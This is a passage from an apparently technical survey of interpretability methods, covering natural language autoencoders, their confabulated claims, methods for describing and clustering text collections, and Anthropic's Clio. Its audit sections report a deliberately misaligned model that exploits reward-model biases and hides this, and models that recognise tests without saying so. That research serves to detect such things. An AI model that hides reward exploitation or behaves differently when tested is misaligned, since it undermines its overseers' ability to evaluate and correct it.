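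A verbalizer can improve on the labels it was trained on, probably because random errors in them partly cancel out over thousands of examples, though systematic errors would remain. The simulation score is a more independent check because it uses true activations, but Li and colleagues trained their scorer on Neuronpedia labels too. Label errors don't affect tests that use no labels, such as predicting the results of interventions or, as in the *SAEExplainer* study, having people choose which passage activates a feature.

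*SAEVerbalizer* includes one informal test on combined directions. Adding a direction for exhaustion to one for deadlines produced the explanation "deadlines and exhaustion", and adding directions for rivers and overflowing produced "river overflow". These combinations had no labels, so the verbalizer was responding to the vectors. But these are selected examples, and the paper gives no success rate.

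### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do most of their training without labels. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both built from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of a token's embedding and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor receives only those paragraphs and predicts the original activation. An SAE also compresses and rebuilds an activation, but it uses a list of active features instead of English text.

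The loss is the average squared distance between an activation **h** and its reconstruction from the explanation *z*:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{h}}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathrm{AV}(\cdot \mid \mathbf{h})}\big[\|\mathbf{h} - \mathrm{AR}(z)\|^2\big]$$

AV is the verbalizer and AR is the reconstructor. All activations are scaled to length 1. Performance is reported as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

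$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{h}}\,\|\mathbf{h} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}\|^2}$$

The denominator is the error from always guessing the average activation $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$. If that error is 0.8 and the NLA's error is 0.24, the FVE is 0.7.

Training begins with a warm-start stage, because an untrained verbalizer writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut off texts at random points, recorded the activation at each cut, and had Claude Opus 4.5 write down what a language model would need to be "thinking about" at that point to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learned to produce Claude's summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. This stage alone gave a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of about 0.3 to 0.4.

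The next stage is reinforcement learning, which uses no summaries. In the open-model version, the verbalizer writes several explanations of each activation, and the reward for each explanation is the negative of its reconstruction error. If three explanations lead to errors of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, training makes the first more probable and the third less probable. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to predict the activations better from the same explanations. The finished NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 had an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

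The loss does not require the explanations to be readable. In early runs without a warm start, some verbalizers began producing garbled text while the FVE kept rising. The warm start and a penalty for moving too far from the verbalizer's initial style together prevent this. The two models could still have developed a hidden code within ordinary English, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the text.

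An NLA takes a lot of compute to train and run. For Gemma 3 27B, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so reading every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### Changing a planned rhyme

The reconstructor also lets researchers test an explanation by editing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the opening line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The NLA's explanation at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line, mentioned a rabbit.

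The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the explanation, "habit" with "house", and "carrots" with "cheese". The reconstructor converted the original and edited explanations into activations, and the researchers added the difference to the model's activation at the line break. At sufficient strength, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

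The edit worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the reconstruction of the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on Haiku 3.5 at a layer where earlier research had found the rhyme plan. These results support the claim that the activation influences the rhyme, but the explanation and reconstruction capture that influence imperfectly.

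The edited explanation contained the word "mouse", so the edit might just have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem because its edit named a rule instead of the answer. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and applied the difference at a single token of the prompt, which made odd answers much more common than a random change did. This is stronger evidence, although the model's original behaviour was sensitive to small details of the set-up.

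### Use in audits

The most convincing case involves a fault in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one transcript, the NLA's explanations referred to Russian before the user mentioned vodka, the only obvious cue. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five such transcripts, each with a different language, the explanations mentioned the right language well before the model used it and rarely mentioned other foreign languages.

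The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. The NLA's output led them to a specific, testable hypothesis, but they needed the search to identify the faulty data.

For a more controlled test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had deliberately misaligned. Its training included documents about a fictional study of biases in reward models, which score a model's responses during training. The model then learned to exploit these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide this. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the common cause of these habits.

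Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to the training data, agents with an NLA found the cause in 12–15% of audits. Agents without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. This is a large relative improvement, but most audits with an NLA still failed.

When agents could search only the pretraining documents, which included the fictional study, searching worked well and the NLA added nothing. The NLA helped agents connect a habit to its cause, but they did not find significantly more habits with it. It also had to read a layer just before the middle of the model, which an auditor of a real model wouldn't know to choose. NLAs for a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models.

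Anthropic has also used NLAs to look for signs that a model recognizes a test without saying so. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 takes destructive actions while coding, the explanations showed such signs in 16% of transcripts, although the model never mentioned suspecting a test. The rate was 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and below 1% in ordinary conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that making test prompts more realistic generally lowered the rate, and that pushing the activations towards or away from "this is a test" raised or lowered it as expected. But they counted a transcript if any one of 50 randomly chosen tokens showed signs, so the rates are useful for comparing tests but don't measure how strongly a model suspects it is being tested.

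A language model that reads only the transcript is an important baseline. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that it would probably do well on all their general tests of NLA explanations. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked for information that Qwen3 8B represents but can't report. They asked it to judge a blogger's age group, a book's period and an essay writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen did better when it read NLA explanations of its own activations than when it read the text. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better still from the text alone. An NLA can reveal what a model represents, but a stronger model may be a better source of facts about the text.

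### Invented details

Explanations from natural language autoencoders (NLAs) contain many false statements about the text that produced the activation. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that, for the Opus 4.6 NLA, 64% of claims about themes were true, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about details. For one text about Korean historical records, the explanation named a real source that the text never mentioned.

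Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. The preceding text contradicted or failed to support 76–93% of the claims in the NLAs' explanations, yet a judge that read only the explanation picked the true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time. Some of the unsupported claims may be reasonable guesses about what comes next, which the preceding text could not confirm.

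One example suggests how both results are possible. The text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly indicated that the passage was about someone's real name but gave three wrong names. A reader could still recognize the right continuation from the explanation.

It is unclear whether training makes false claims more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their rate stayed roughly flat. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported claims increased as reconstruction improved. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, the share of plausible claims from a Qwen2.5 7B NLA fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% after reinforcement learning. The studies used different models and judges, but none found that better reconstruction made the explanations more truthful.

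### No pressure towards truth

The training loss compares two vectors and doesn't measure whether the claims in a description are true. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tests the effect of this by asking Claude to make every statement in the warm-start summaries false. After reinforcement learning, the natural language autoencoder trained this way had a fraction of variance explained of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normal one, but only 0.7% of its claims were plausible.

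Part of the reason may be that Claude still usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each summary, which concerns that last word, reached an FVE of 0.67. A few correct words may therefore account for most of the reconstruction, even when the other paragraphs are wrong. False statements can also improve the reconstruction if they vary with the text in a consistent way that the reconstructor can learn.

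Reinforcement learning removed material that was useless for reconstruction. When the researchers had Claude work a love of Carthage into its summaries, mentions of Carthage almost disappeared within 200 training steps. Training therefore discourages irrelevant text, but a false statement can survive if it helps reconstruct the activation.

The loss can also fail to reward true information. Lek and colleagues show that, for activations of length 1, the lowest possible expected error given an explanation is 2 − 2‖**μ**‖, where **μ** is the average of the activations that fit the explanation. If the activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, the average is zero, so the lowest error is 2. An explanation that correctly narrows the options to left or right still leaves an average of zero, so it earns no extra reward. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, has the reconstructor remove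 noise from a corrupted activation using the explanation. Knowing that the activation points left or right helps with this task. On three models, Flow-NLA kept most of the gains in usefulness, and unsupported claims grew less.

Bazzani and Mossing instead directly rewarded true claims, as judged by another language model, during the last 50 steps of training, and the claims became substantially more accurate. When they used this reward throughout training, the explanations became vague and hedged. They also found that a high FVE is a poor guide to when to stop training. Results on all their tests improved during the first 100 steps, but the explanations later became less informative about a book's period and about methods for solving maths problems, even as reconstruction continued to improve.

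### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that even a perfect reconstruction would not show that an explanation is true. They distinguish between identifying a state and describing what it does. Take the explanation that a state fires on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right vector, and the second part could then be deleted without lowering the reconstruction score. Replacing the second part with a false account of the state's purpose would change the score only as far as the new words changed the reconstruction.

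Evidence from a similar system, which the independent researcher Slava Chalnev developed at about the same time as Anthropic, supports the same conclusion. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the system's explanations identified the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but that simple linear classifiers were better at determining properties of the same activations. Chalnev took the 95.7% result mainly as confirmation that the training loop worked, not that the explanations were good.

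Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already offered some evidence that the truth of an explanation's claims affects reconstruction. Removing a true claim from an explanation increased the error more than removing a false one, and removing a false claim related to the text increased it more than removing an unrelated one. These differences were too noisy to verify individual claims. Šekrst and Geld reply that one would expect this order if the reconstructor responds to closeness in meaning, since true claims are usually the closest. All the claims removed were also about the text, so the test doesn't cover claims about what the model is doing.

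The editing experiments are a better answer, because they check a claim against the model's behaviour. Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited words pick out states that affect the output, and they recommend the same method for testing other claims. They still object that the experiments don't show what those states represent. Changing "reward" to "penalty" alters the model's choice, but the state could be a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers. The tests of evaluation awareness have a similar gap, because a state that registers artificial-looking prompts would respond to more realistic wording in the same way as a belief that the conversation is a test.

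This argument shows that a high FVE does not prove an explanation correct, though Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not treat it as proof. The argument is weaker against the cases they checked by other means, such as the faulty training data.

### How to read the output

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading NLA explanations for their themes and giving little weight to details. A claim deserves more trust if it recurs in the explanations of several nearby tokens, because true claims recurred more often than false ones. Readers can check claims about the text against the text itself, but they should treat claims about the model's reasoning as hypotheses and test them with another method, such as steering, changing the prompt or searching the training data.

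Asking an activation oracle whether the model represents the user as Russian suggests an answer to the oracle. An NLA receives no question, so an unexpected mention of Russian in its output is stronger evidence that the model represents the user that way.

Šekrst and Geld object that the advice works best where it is least needed, because researchers can often verify a hypothesis about ordinary behaviour but may have no independent way to check whether a production model has a hidden goal or believes it is being tested. They propose separating the parts of an explanation that identify a state from the parts that describe its role, and marking the role descriptions as hypotheses until they pass an intervention test. They also propose publishing the rate of false claims about the text alongside every explanation, as a minimum estimate of the error rate for claims nobody can check. This assumes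 that NLAs are wrong at least as often about a model's reasoning as about its text, which no one has measured.

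## Describing groups of texts and the differences between them

A description of a collection of texts is easier to check than a claim about a model's internal state, because a reader can check each text against the description. For example, a reader can tell whether an airline review "mentions a lack of legroom". If a language model can make that judgment reliably, a program can count how often the description is true in each group of texts, and other people can repeat the count.

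### Proposing differences and checking them

Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, built a system that uses two models to describe how groups of texts differ. A proposer suggests descriptions that might be true of one group more often than of another, and a verifier checks them on many more texts. To explain a neuron, the system compares texts that activate it with texts that don't. To label a cluster, it compares the cluster's texts with all the others.

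The proposer, GPT-3, could read only five texts from each group at a time. Zhong and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to tell the groups apart and built many of the prompts from the texts it was most confident about. GPT-3 produced 60 candidate descriptions from different samples. For each candidate, the verifier then read 400 random pairs of texts, one from each group, and judged whether the description fitted the first text better than the second. The system returned the five candidates that did best.

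Zhong and colleagues tested it on 54 datasets for which people had already described one of the two groups. With a smaller version of GPT-3 and no verifier, at least one of the five descriptions was close to a human one for 7% of the datasets. Adding the verifier raised this to 31%, training the proposer to 61%, and switching to the largest GPT-3 to 76%.

Sometimes the system was more accurate than the people. Several research groups had used one dataset to test whether models can tell subjective from objective sentences. The system described the "objective" sentences as plot summaries of films and the "subjective" ones as quotes from film reviews, and the dataset's creators had collected them from those sources.

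The system also described ten clusters of Wikipedia sentences about as well as an expert. Annotators saw one sentence from a cluster and one from outside it, and judged which fitted a description better. They picked the sentence from the cluster 80% of the time with the system's descriptions and 77% of the time with the expert's. But the expert had chosen the best of the system's five descriptions for each cluster, so the process was not fully automatic.

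### Measuring a difference

People usually want to know about a particular kind of difference, such as the side effects of two drugs. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, added the user's goal to the proposer's prompt and changed the score. The validity of a hypothesis *h* about groups *A* and *B* is

$$V(h) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim A}[T(h,x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim B}[T(h,x)]$$

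Here *T*(*h*, *x*) is the certainty, from 0 to 1, that *h* is true of text *x*. Suppose "mentions a lack of legroom" is true of 30 out of 100 reviews of a low-cost airline and 14 out of 100 reviews of its parent company. Then *V* is 0.30 − 0.14 = 0.16. The standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7/100 + 0.14 × 0.86/100), or about 0.057. A difference this large would therefore arise by chance about 3 times in 1,000.

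The proposer and the validator (a smaller model, Flan-T5) worked on one half of the texts, and human judges tested selected hypotheses on the other half. These are five of the hypotheses that passed both tests:

| Hypothesis | *V* from the model | *V* from people, on held-out texts |
|---|---|---|
| Obama's speeches on immigration argue for fair treatment more often than Trump's | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Trump's refer to illegal immigrants as criminals more often than Obama's | 0.19 | 0.09 |
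| One language model's errors involve informal text more often than another's | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Reviews of Air Canada's low-cost subsidiary mention a lack of legroom more often | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| Women's accounts of happy moments mention children or family more often than men's | 0.11 | 0.08 |

The model's estimate is higher than the human one in every row, and at least about double it in four. The gap is probably mainly because Flan-T5 judged the texts differently from people. Picking the hypotheses that did best on the first half of the texts would also favour lucky ones, but luck can explain very little of the gap because the model's p-values were so small (10⁻⁸ or less). The model's estimates still ranked the hypotheses in roughly the same order as the human estimates, with a rank correlation of 0.71.

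Both the goal and the validator made a large difference on synthetic problems with a known answer. In each problem, the two groups of texts differed in a way relevant to the goal and also in a more obvious way, such as language. With GPT-4 as the proposer, the system found the right answer 27% of the time, compared with 15% without the goal, 8% without the validator and 5% without either. The models used were from 2023, and a current model would presumably do better.

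### Testing many hypotheses at once

A system that proposes 60 hypotheses and accepts any with a p-value below 0.05 will accept three on average even if none is true. Zhong and colleagues limit such errors with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest *k* for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

and accepts the first *k* hypotheses. On average, at most a share *q* of the accepted hypotheses should then be false.

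Suppose there are five hypotheses and *q* is 0.1, so the limits are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10. If the p-values are 0.001, 0.012, 0.055, 0.30 and 0.62, the procedure accepts the first three hypotheses. The third would have failed a fixed threshold of 0.05, but here its limit is 0.06 because two other hypotheses have smaller p-values.

The full system produced 3,296 discoveries on 675 real problems. Human judgments for 21 of them cost about $1,500, and 13 remained significant after correction for multiple testing, with *q* at 0.1. Because the judges used fresh texts, the correction had to cover only those 21 tests instead of thousands. But Zhong and colleagues had picked the 21 partly because they looked likely to pass, so their pass rate is weak evidence about the other 3,275.

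A hypothesis can also pass every test without being useful. If one group contains essays with high marks, "achieves higher scores" has a validity of 1 but does not describe writing style. Giving the proposer the user's goal raised the share of fully relevant hypotheses from 52% to 79%. Neither the goal nor the correction helps the system identify causes. For example, women may mention children more often only because they mention people of all kinds more often, and the system would not detect this.

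### Clusters defined by sentences

Comparing two groups requires having the groups already. The usual way to find them is to cluster the texts' embeddings and name the clusters afterwards, but then nothing guarantees that a short description fits any of the clusters. Wang, Shang and Zhong (2023), in *Goal-Driven Explainable Clustering via Language Descriptions*, reverse the order. A language model reads samples of the texts with the user's goal and proposes 30 to 50 descriptions. A second model decides, for every text and every description, whether the description is true of the text. An optimizer then selects *K* descriptions so that each text fits as close to one of them as possible. If *m* is the number of selected descriptions that fit a text, that text adds this penalty:

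$$f(m) = \begin{cases} 1 - m & \text{if } m < 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } m = 1 \\ \lambda(m-1) & \text{if } m > 1 \end{cases}$$

Take the five chatbot messages that illustrated k-means, and suppose the first model proposes four descriptions:

| Message | Is about programming | Is about cooking | Asks a question | Names a programming language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix this Python error | yes | no | no | yes |
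| Why does my loop never end? | yes | no | yes | no |
| Sort a list in Java | yes | no | no | yes |
| A recipe for lentil soup | no | yes | no | no |
| How long do I boil eggs? | no | yes | yes | no |

With *K* at 2 and λ at 0.5, "is about programming" and "is about cooking" have a penalty of 0, because each message fits exactly one description. "Is about programming" and "asks a question" have a penalty of 1.5, which is 1 because the soup message fits neither description and 0.5 because the loop message fits both. If the goal were to group messages by how users phrase them, the model might propose "asks a question" and "is not a question", and the same messages would form different clusters.

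Clustering embeddings worked about as well as Wang and colleagues' method when the goal was to find topics. On one collection of news articles, their method recovered the known topics with an F1 of 0.70, compared with 0.69 for k-means on embeddings from a model that accepts instructions. When the goal was to group by location instead, their method scored 0.76 and the embeddings 0.54. On synthetic texts meant to be grouped by language, their method scored 0.97. The embeddings scored 0.25, no better than random, because they still grouped the texts by topic. Grouping by writing style was hard for both methods. Wang and colleagues' method scored 0.31, or 0.45 with stronger models, compared with 0.27 for random groups.

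In one test, people saw a text and two explanations, and had to pick the one that described the text's cluster. They were right 80% of the time with this method and 71% with clusters of embeddings. Part of that gap may be due to how the explanations were written, since the embedding clusters were explained with lists of typical words instead of sentences.

The method's main weakness is that it leaves many texts out. On 12 realistic problems, only 66% of the texts fitted any of the eight selected descriptions, and 60% fitted exactly one. K-means puts every text in a cluster, but Wang and colleagues point out that leaving a text out may be more honest than forcing it into a group where it doesn't belong.

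*Explaining Datasets in Words* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) improves the search for descriptions by combining sentences with vectors. The algorithm first finds a vector for each cluster that is similar to the embeddings of its texts. It then sorts a sample of texts from least to most similar to the vector and asks a language model what the texts near the end have in common. For each candidate sentence, it gets a yes-or-no answer on whether the sentence is true of each text, and it keeps the sentences whose answers correlate best with the similarities. Finally, it repeatedly removes the least useful sentence and looks for a better one.

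This is similar to what an explainer and scorer do for a feature. The vector corresponds to the unit, the similarities correspond to activations, and the correlation resembles a simulation score. On five datasets with known topics, the full algorithm recovered the topics with an average F1 of 0.64. Asking a language model directly for a list of topics scored 0.27, and trying random candidate sentences without the vectors scored 0.56. Wang and colleagues' earlier method scored 0.62. Both that method and the full algorithm check sentences against the texts, which accounts for most of the improvement over direct prompting.

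The same sentences can be used in other statistical models. When Zhong and colleagues used them to predict which of two chatbots people preferred, they found that Llama 3 70B did better than Claude 3 Opus on open-ended questions and worse on technical ones. The maintainers of the site where people compared the chatbots had reached the same conclusion by hand. The drawback is that the method needs many model calls, because a language model has to judge every candidate sentence on every text.

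### Topic methods built on language models

Three other methods have a language model write the topics. TopicGPT (2023) goes through a sample of texts, matching each one to an existing topic or adding a new one. It then merges near-duplicate topics and assigns the final topics to the whole collection. LLooM (2024) condenses texts into short points, clusters the points, and writes a concept for each cluster with an explicit test that a model can apply to every text. TnT-LLM (2024) drafts a taxonomy from summaries of one batch of texts and revises it with each further batch. A language model then labels a sample of texts, and a small classifier trained on those labels labels the rest, which avoids most of the cost of running a large model on every text.

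LLooM still uses embeddings to group its points, so the two approaches overlap. Accuracy depends more on whether a model tests each description on the original texts than on which approach is used.

### Sparse autoencoders as tools for data analysis

An SAE can supply thousands of candidate descriptions at once. Movva and colleagues introduced HypotheSAEs in 2025 to find properties of a text that predict an outcome, such as a review's rating. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* describes the method's three steps. First, an SAE converts each text's embedding into a few active features. A statistical model then selects the features that best predict the outcome. This model can be LASSO, a regression that penalizes large coefficients and sets most of them to zero. Finally, a language model compares texts that strongly activate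 a selected feature with texts that don't activate it at all, and writes the difference as a hypothesis.

The last step is ordinary feature explanation and can fail in the same ways. Suppose a feature fires on complaints about refunds and about late deliveries, but the language model names it "mentions a refund". The statistics show only that the feature predicts low ratings, not that reviews mentioning refunds have low ratings. To test the second claim, someone has to check which new reviews mention a refund and whether those have low ratings.

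A selected feature may also predict the outcome only because it is correlated with another variable. If long reviews tend to have low ratings and mention refunds, the refund feature will predict the rating even if refunds are irrelevant. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation* addresses this by including variables such as length in the second step, so that a feature has to improve on the prediction those variables already give.

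Selecting features and testing them on the same data is also risky, because the best of several thousand will look predictive partly by luck. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) uses an SAE trained on an outside corpus and does not use the outcome to choose features. The researcher can then test all the features formally, but must correct for a very large number of tests. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead uses features on labelled text to analyse how a classifier behaves.

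Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, take the features from inside a language model instead of from text embeddings. They run each text through Llama 3.3 70B and record the highest activation of each of about 61,000 described features. Llama only processes the texts, so they can come from people or any other model. To compare two datasets, the researchers calculate the difference between the shares of texts in which each feature is active. For example, if a feature for clarifying questions is active in 30% of one chatbot's answers and 10% of another's, the difference is 20 percentage points.

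To compare chatbots, Jiang and colleagues had a language model rewrite the existing descriptions of the 200 features with the largest differences and summarize them as up to ten hypotheses. A second model then checked every answer against each hypothesis. In their baselines, a language model read pairs of answers to the same prompt, listed the differences, and then summarized or clustered the lists. The SAE's hypotheses had larger verified differences on average than the baselines' hypotheses, and the baselines cost two to eight times as much. Jiang and colleagues found, for example, that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions more often than nine other models, by 20 points.

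Jiang and colleagues note that the SAE tended to find specific habits, such as asking a clarifying question, while the baselines found broader qualities, such as flawed reasoning. A broad quality may matter more to a user even if a judge finds a smaller difference between the groups in how often it appears.

The SAE has a clearer advantage at finding rare combinations. Jiang and colleagues hid ten unusual texts among 990 ordinary ones, including Croatian texts full of emojis. For each pair of features *i* and *j*, they calculated

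$$\mathrm{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\log\dfrac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}}{-\log p(i,j)}$$

where *p*(*i*) is the share of texts that activate feature *i* and *p*(*i*, *j*) is the share that activate both. The result is 0 if the features are independent and 1 if they always occur together, however rare they are. Pairs with a high value but dissimilar descriptions included the hidden combinations. A language model that read all 1,000 texts found them only some of the time, and reshuffling the texts changed what it found.

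The same kind of search also found a pattern in the training data of the open model Tulu 3. Maths prompts in a particular format trigger the phrase "I hope it is correct" in its answers.

### Is the summary true of its members?

A cluster summary can fail by being false of some members, by being too vague to distinguish the cluster from others, or by leaving out what most members have in common. *COMPREHEND* (Balakrishnan, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measures each failure separately on prompts that people have sent to chatbots. Entailment is the share of the summary's content that a member supports. Specificity is the average entailment for members minus the entailment for a very similar prompt outside the cluster. Informativeness is the share of a member's important content that the summary keeps.

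COMPREHEND itself builds a tree from the bottom up. It pairs similar prompts, has a language model write what both prompts in a pair ask for, and then pairs the results, until a single summary remains. Each summary may include only what its two sources share. Balakrishnan and colleagues compared it with EvalTree, which splits the prompts with k-means and gives each cluster a short name. They tested summaries against two randomly chosen prompts from anywhere below them in the tree. These are the results on 256 prompts, in percent except for the last column:

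| Method | Entailment, average | Entailment, worse of the two | Informativeness | Specificity | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvalTree | 36.3 | 22.6 | 22.9 | 13.0 | 6 |
| EvalTree, asked for longer names | 29.9 | 17.6 | 41.7 | 17.3 | 19 |
| EvalTree, summarizing what the original prompts share | 50.4 | 35.5 | 41.0 | 23.8 | 21 |
| COMPREHEND | 55.9 | 41.7 | 49.1 | 32.5 | 22 |

Asking EvalTree for longer names made them more informative but less accurate. Asking it to name what the original prompts had in common improved both qualities, and this change accounts for most of COMPREHEND's gain in entailment, while the way COMPREHEND groups the prompts contributes less. But an average prompt supports only a little over half of COMPREHEND's summary, and when two prompts are picked at random, the one that fits the summary less well supports about 42% of it.

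These scores come from a language model, GPT-5.4 mini, and the human check on them is weak. On 30 summaries, people's entailment ratings averaged 66% for cluster members and 59% for the similar prompt outside the cluster, close to the model's 66% and 60%. But two people's ratings correlated at only 0.12, so there was little human consensus to compare the model with. The gap between members and outsiders was also far smaller than the 32.5 points in the main test, which suggests that specificity depends heavily on which summaries and prompts are sampled.

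Balakrishnan and colleagues also tested whether the summaries help predict a chatbot's scores. A language model read each tree, with the chatbot's average score for every cluster, and wrote a report on the chatbot's strengths and weaknesses. It then used the report to predict the chatbot's score on each prompt. For Llama 2 7B, the predictions' correlation with the true scores was 0.45 with COMPREHEND and 0.36 with EvalTree, but for Gemma 7B the two were nearly equal, at 0.20 and 0.19. The test used the same 64 prompts that the trees had summarized, so it doesn't show whether the reports would predict scores on new ones.

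### Recovering groups and covering the collection

With a good set of summaries, a reader should be able to sort the texts back into their clusters. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Much Structure Do LLMs Need?*, applied this test to 100 published reviews that each map a research field by clustering its papers. They repeated each review's database search, grouped the papers by shared references, and had language models describe the clusters from different amounts of evidence.

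To measure recovery, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez assigned each paper to the description with the most similar embedding and compared the result with the original clusters. They used the adjusted Rand index, which is 0 on average for random groupings and 1 for identical ones. Coverage is the average similarity between each sentence in the papers' abstracts and the description closest to it. These are the median scores:

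| Source of the descriptions | Coverage | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Model given only the search query | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Model given all papers, ungrouped | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Model given all papers, grouped by cluster | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Model given the ten most central papers in each cluster | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| People who wrote the published review | 0.43 | 0.05 |

All the models' descriptions were very similar in meaning to the human ones, scoring above 0.8 on a standard measure, even when the model had seen no papers. A model that knows the field can guess its likely main themes, so similarity to a human description is almost no evidence that a summary fits its cluster.

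The reviewers described the clusters in their own analyses, which may differ from the rebuilt ones, so their low score for recovery doesn't mean their descriptions were bad. No method scored highly, partly because shared references define these clusters, and papers on similar subjects may cite different work.

### Texts at the edge of a cluster

Many systems summarize a cluster from only the texts nearest its centre to save money. *Reasoning-Based Refinement of Unsupervised Text Clusters with LLMs* (Islam, 2026) clusters social media posts about veganism and has a language model summarize the five posts closest to each centre. The model then checks the summary against the same five posts and discards the cluster if they don't support it. This catches some bad clusters, such as one that mixed advice on folic acid in pregnancy with insults about eating animal products. But the check can't detect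 problems in the rest of the cluster, because the model reads only those five posts.

Suppose a cluster contains 60 requests for recipes and 40 questions about food poisoning. For simplicity, suppose also that each text's position is a single number, about 0 for the recipe requests and about 10 for the food poisoning questions. The cluster's centre is the average position, 4. The recipe requests are about 4 away from it and the food poisoning questions about 6 away, so the five nearest texts are all recipe requests. The model writes "requests for recipes", which fits all five texts but is wrong for the 40 questions about food poisoning.

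Islam found that summaries were much the same with three, five or seven posts. The same would be true in this example, because the seven texts nearest the centre are also recipe requests. Stable summaries suggest that the texts near the centre are alike, but they don't indicate whether the rest of the cluster resembles them. Explainers have the same problem when they read only a feature's top-activating examples.

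The results on research papers partly support this. Descriptions based on every paper in a cluster recovered the clusters best in 51 of the 100 reviews, compared with 22 for descriptions based on the ten most central papers. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez suggest that when papers are grouped by shared references, some of a cluster's themes appear mainly in its peripheral papers. When they grouped papers by direct citations instead, descriptions based on the ten central papers did about as well as those based on the whole cluster (a median recovery of 0.33 compared with 0.32), perhaps because a few influential papers link the others in such a cluster.

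Checking the summary against randomly chosen members is an easy remedy. In the recipe example, two random texts would include at least one question about food poisoning 64% of the time, and ten would almost always include one. Random checks are much less likely to find small groups. If only 2% of the texts were about food poisoning, ten random texts would include none of them about four times out of five. Reading the texts farthest from the centre may reveal such a group sooner, although some of those texts will be there only because k-means must assign every text to a cluster.

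## Clio and the summarizing of AI conversations at scale

Anthropic built Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, to learn what people do with its chatbot, Claude, without having employees read the conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe in *Clio* how a language model summarizes each conversation, k-means groups the summaries by their embeddings, and a language model names the groups. Clio's users normally see only the names, descriptions and sizes of the groups, so they can't check a name against the conversations behind it. The accuracy of each step therefore matters more than it would for a public collection of texts.

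### One conversation's path through Clio

In an invented conversation, a user in Leeds writes that their landlord, Mr Hughes, is keeping a £900 deposit because of a stain that was there from the start, and asks Claude for a letter. The user then asks for a firmer version and, finally, for a recipe for a housewarming party.

An analyst first chooses the facets, the questions that Clio will answer about every conversation. A program can answer some of them, such as how many messages the user sent, and Claude answers the rest. In 2024 the model was Claude 3 Haiku, which was small and cheap. Its prompt limited open-ended answers to two sentences and prohibited names and other proper nouns.

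| Facet | Answer |
|---|---|
| Number of user messages | 3 |
| Language | English |
| How concerning the conversation is, from 1 to 5 | 1 |
| The user's overall request | To write a letter asking a landlord to return a tenancy deposit |

The last answer leaves out Mr Hughes and Leeds, as the prompt requires, but it also leaves out the recipe.

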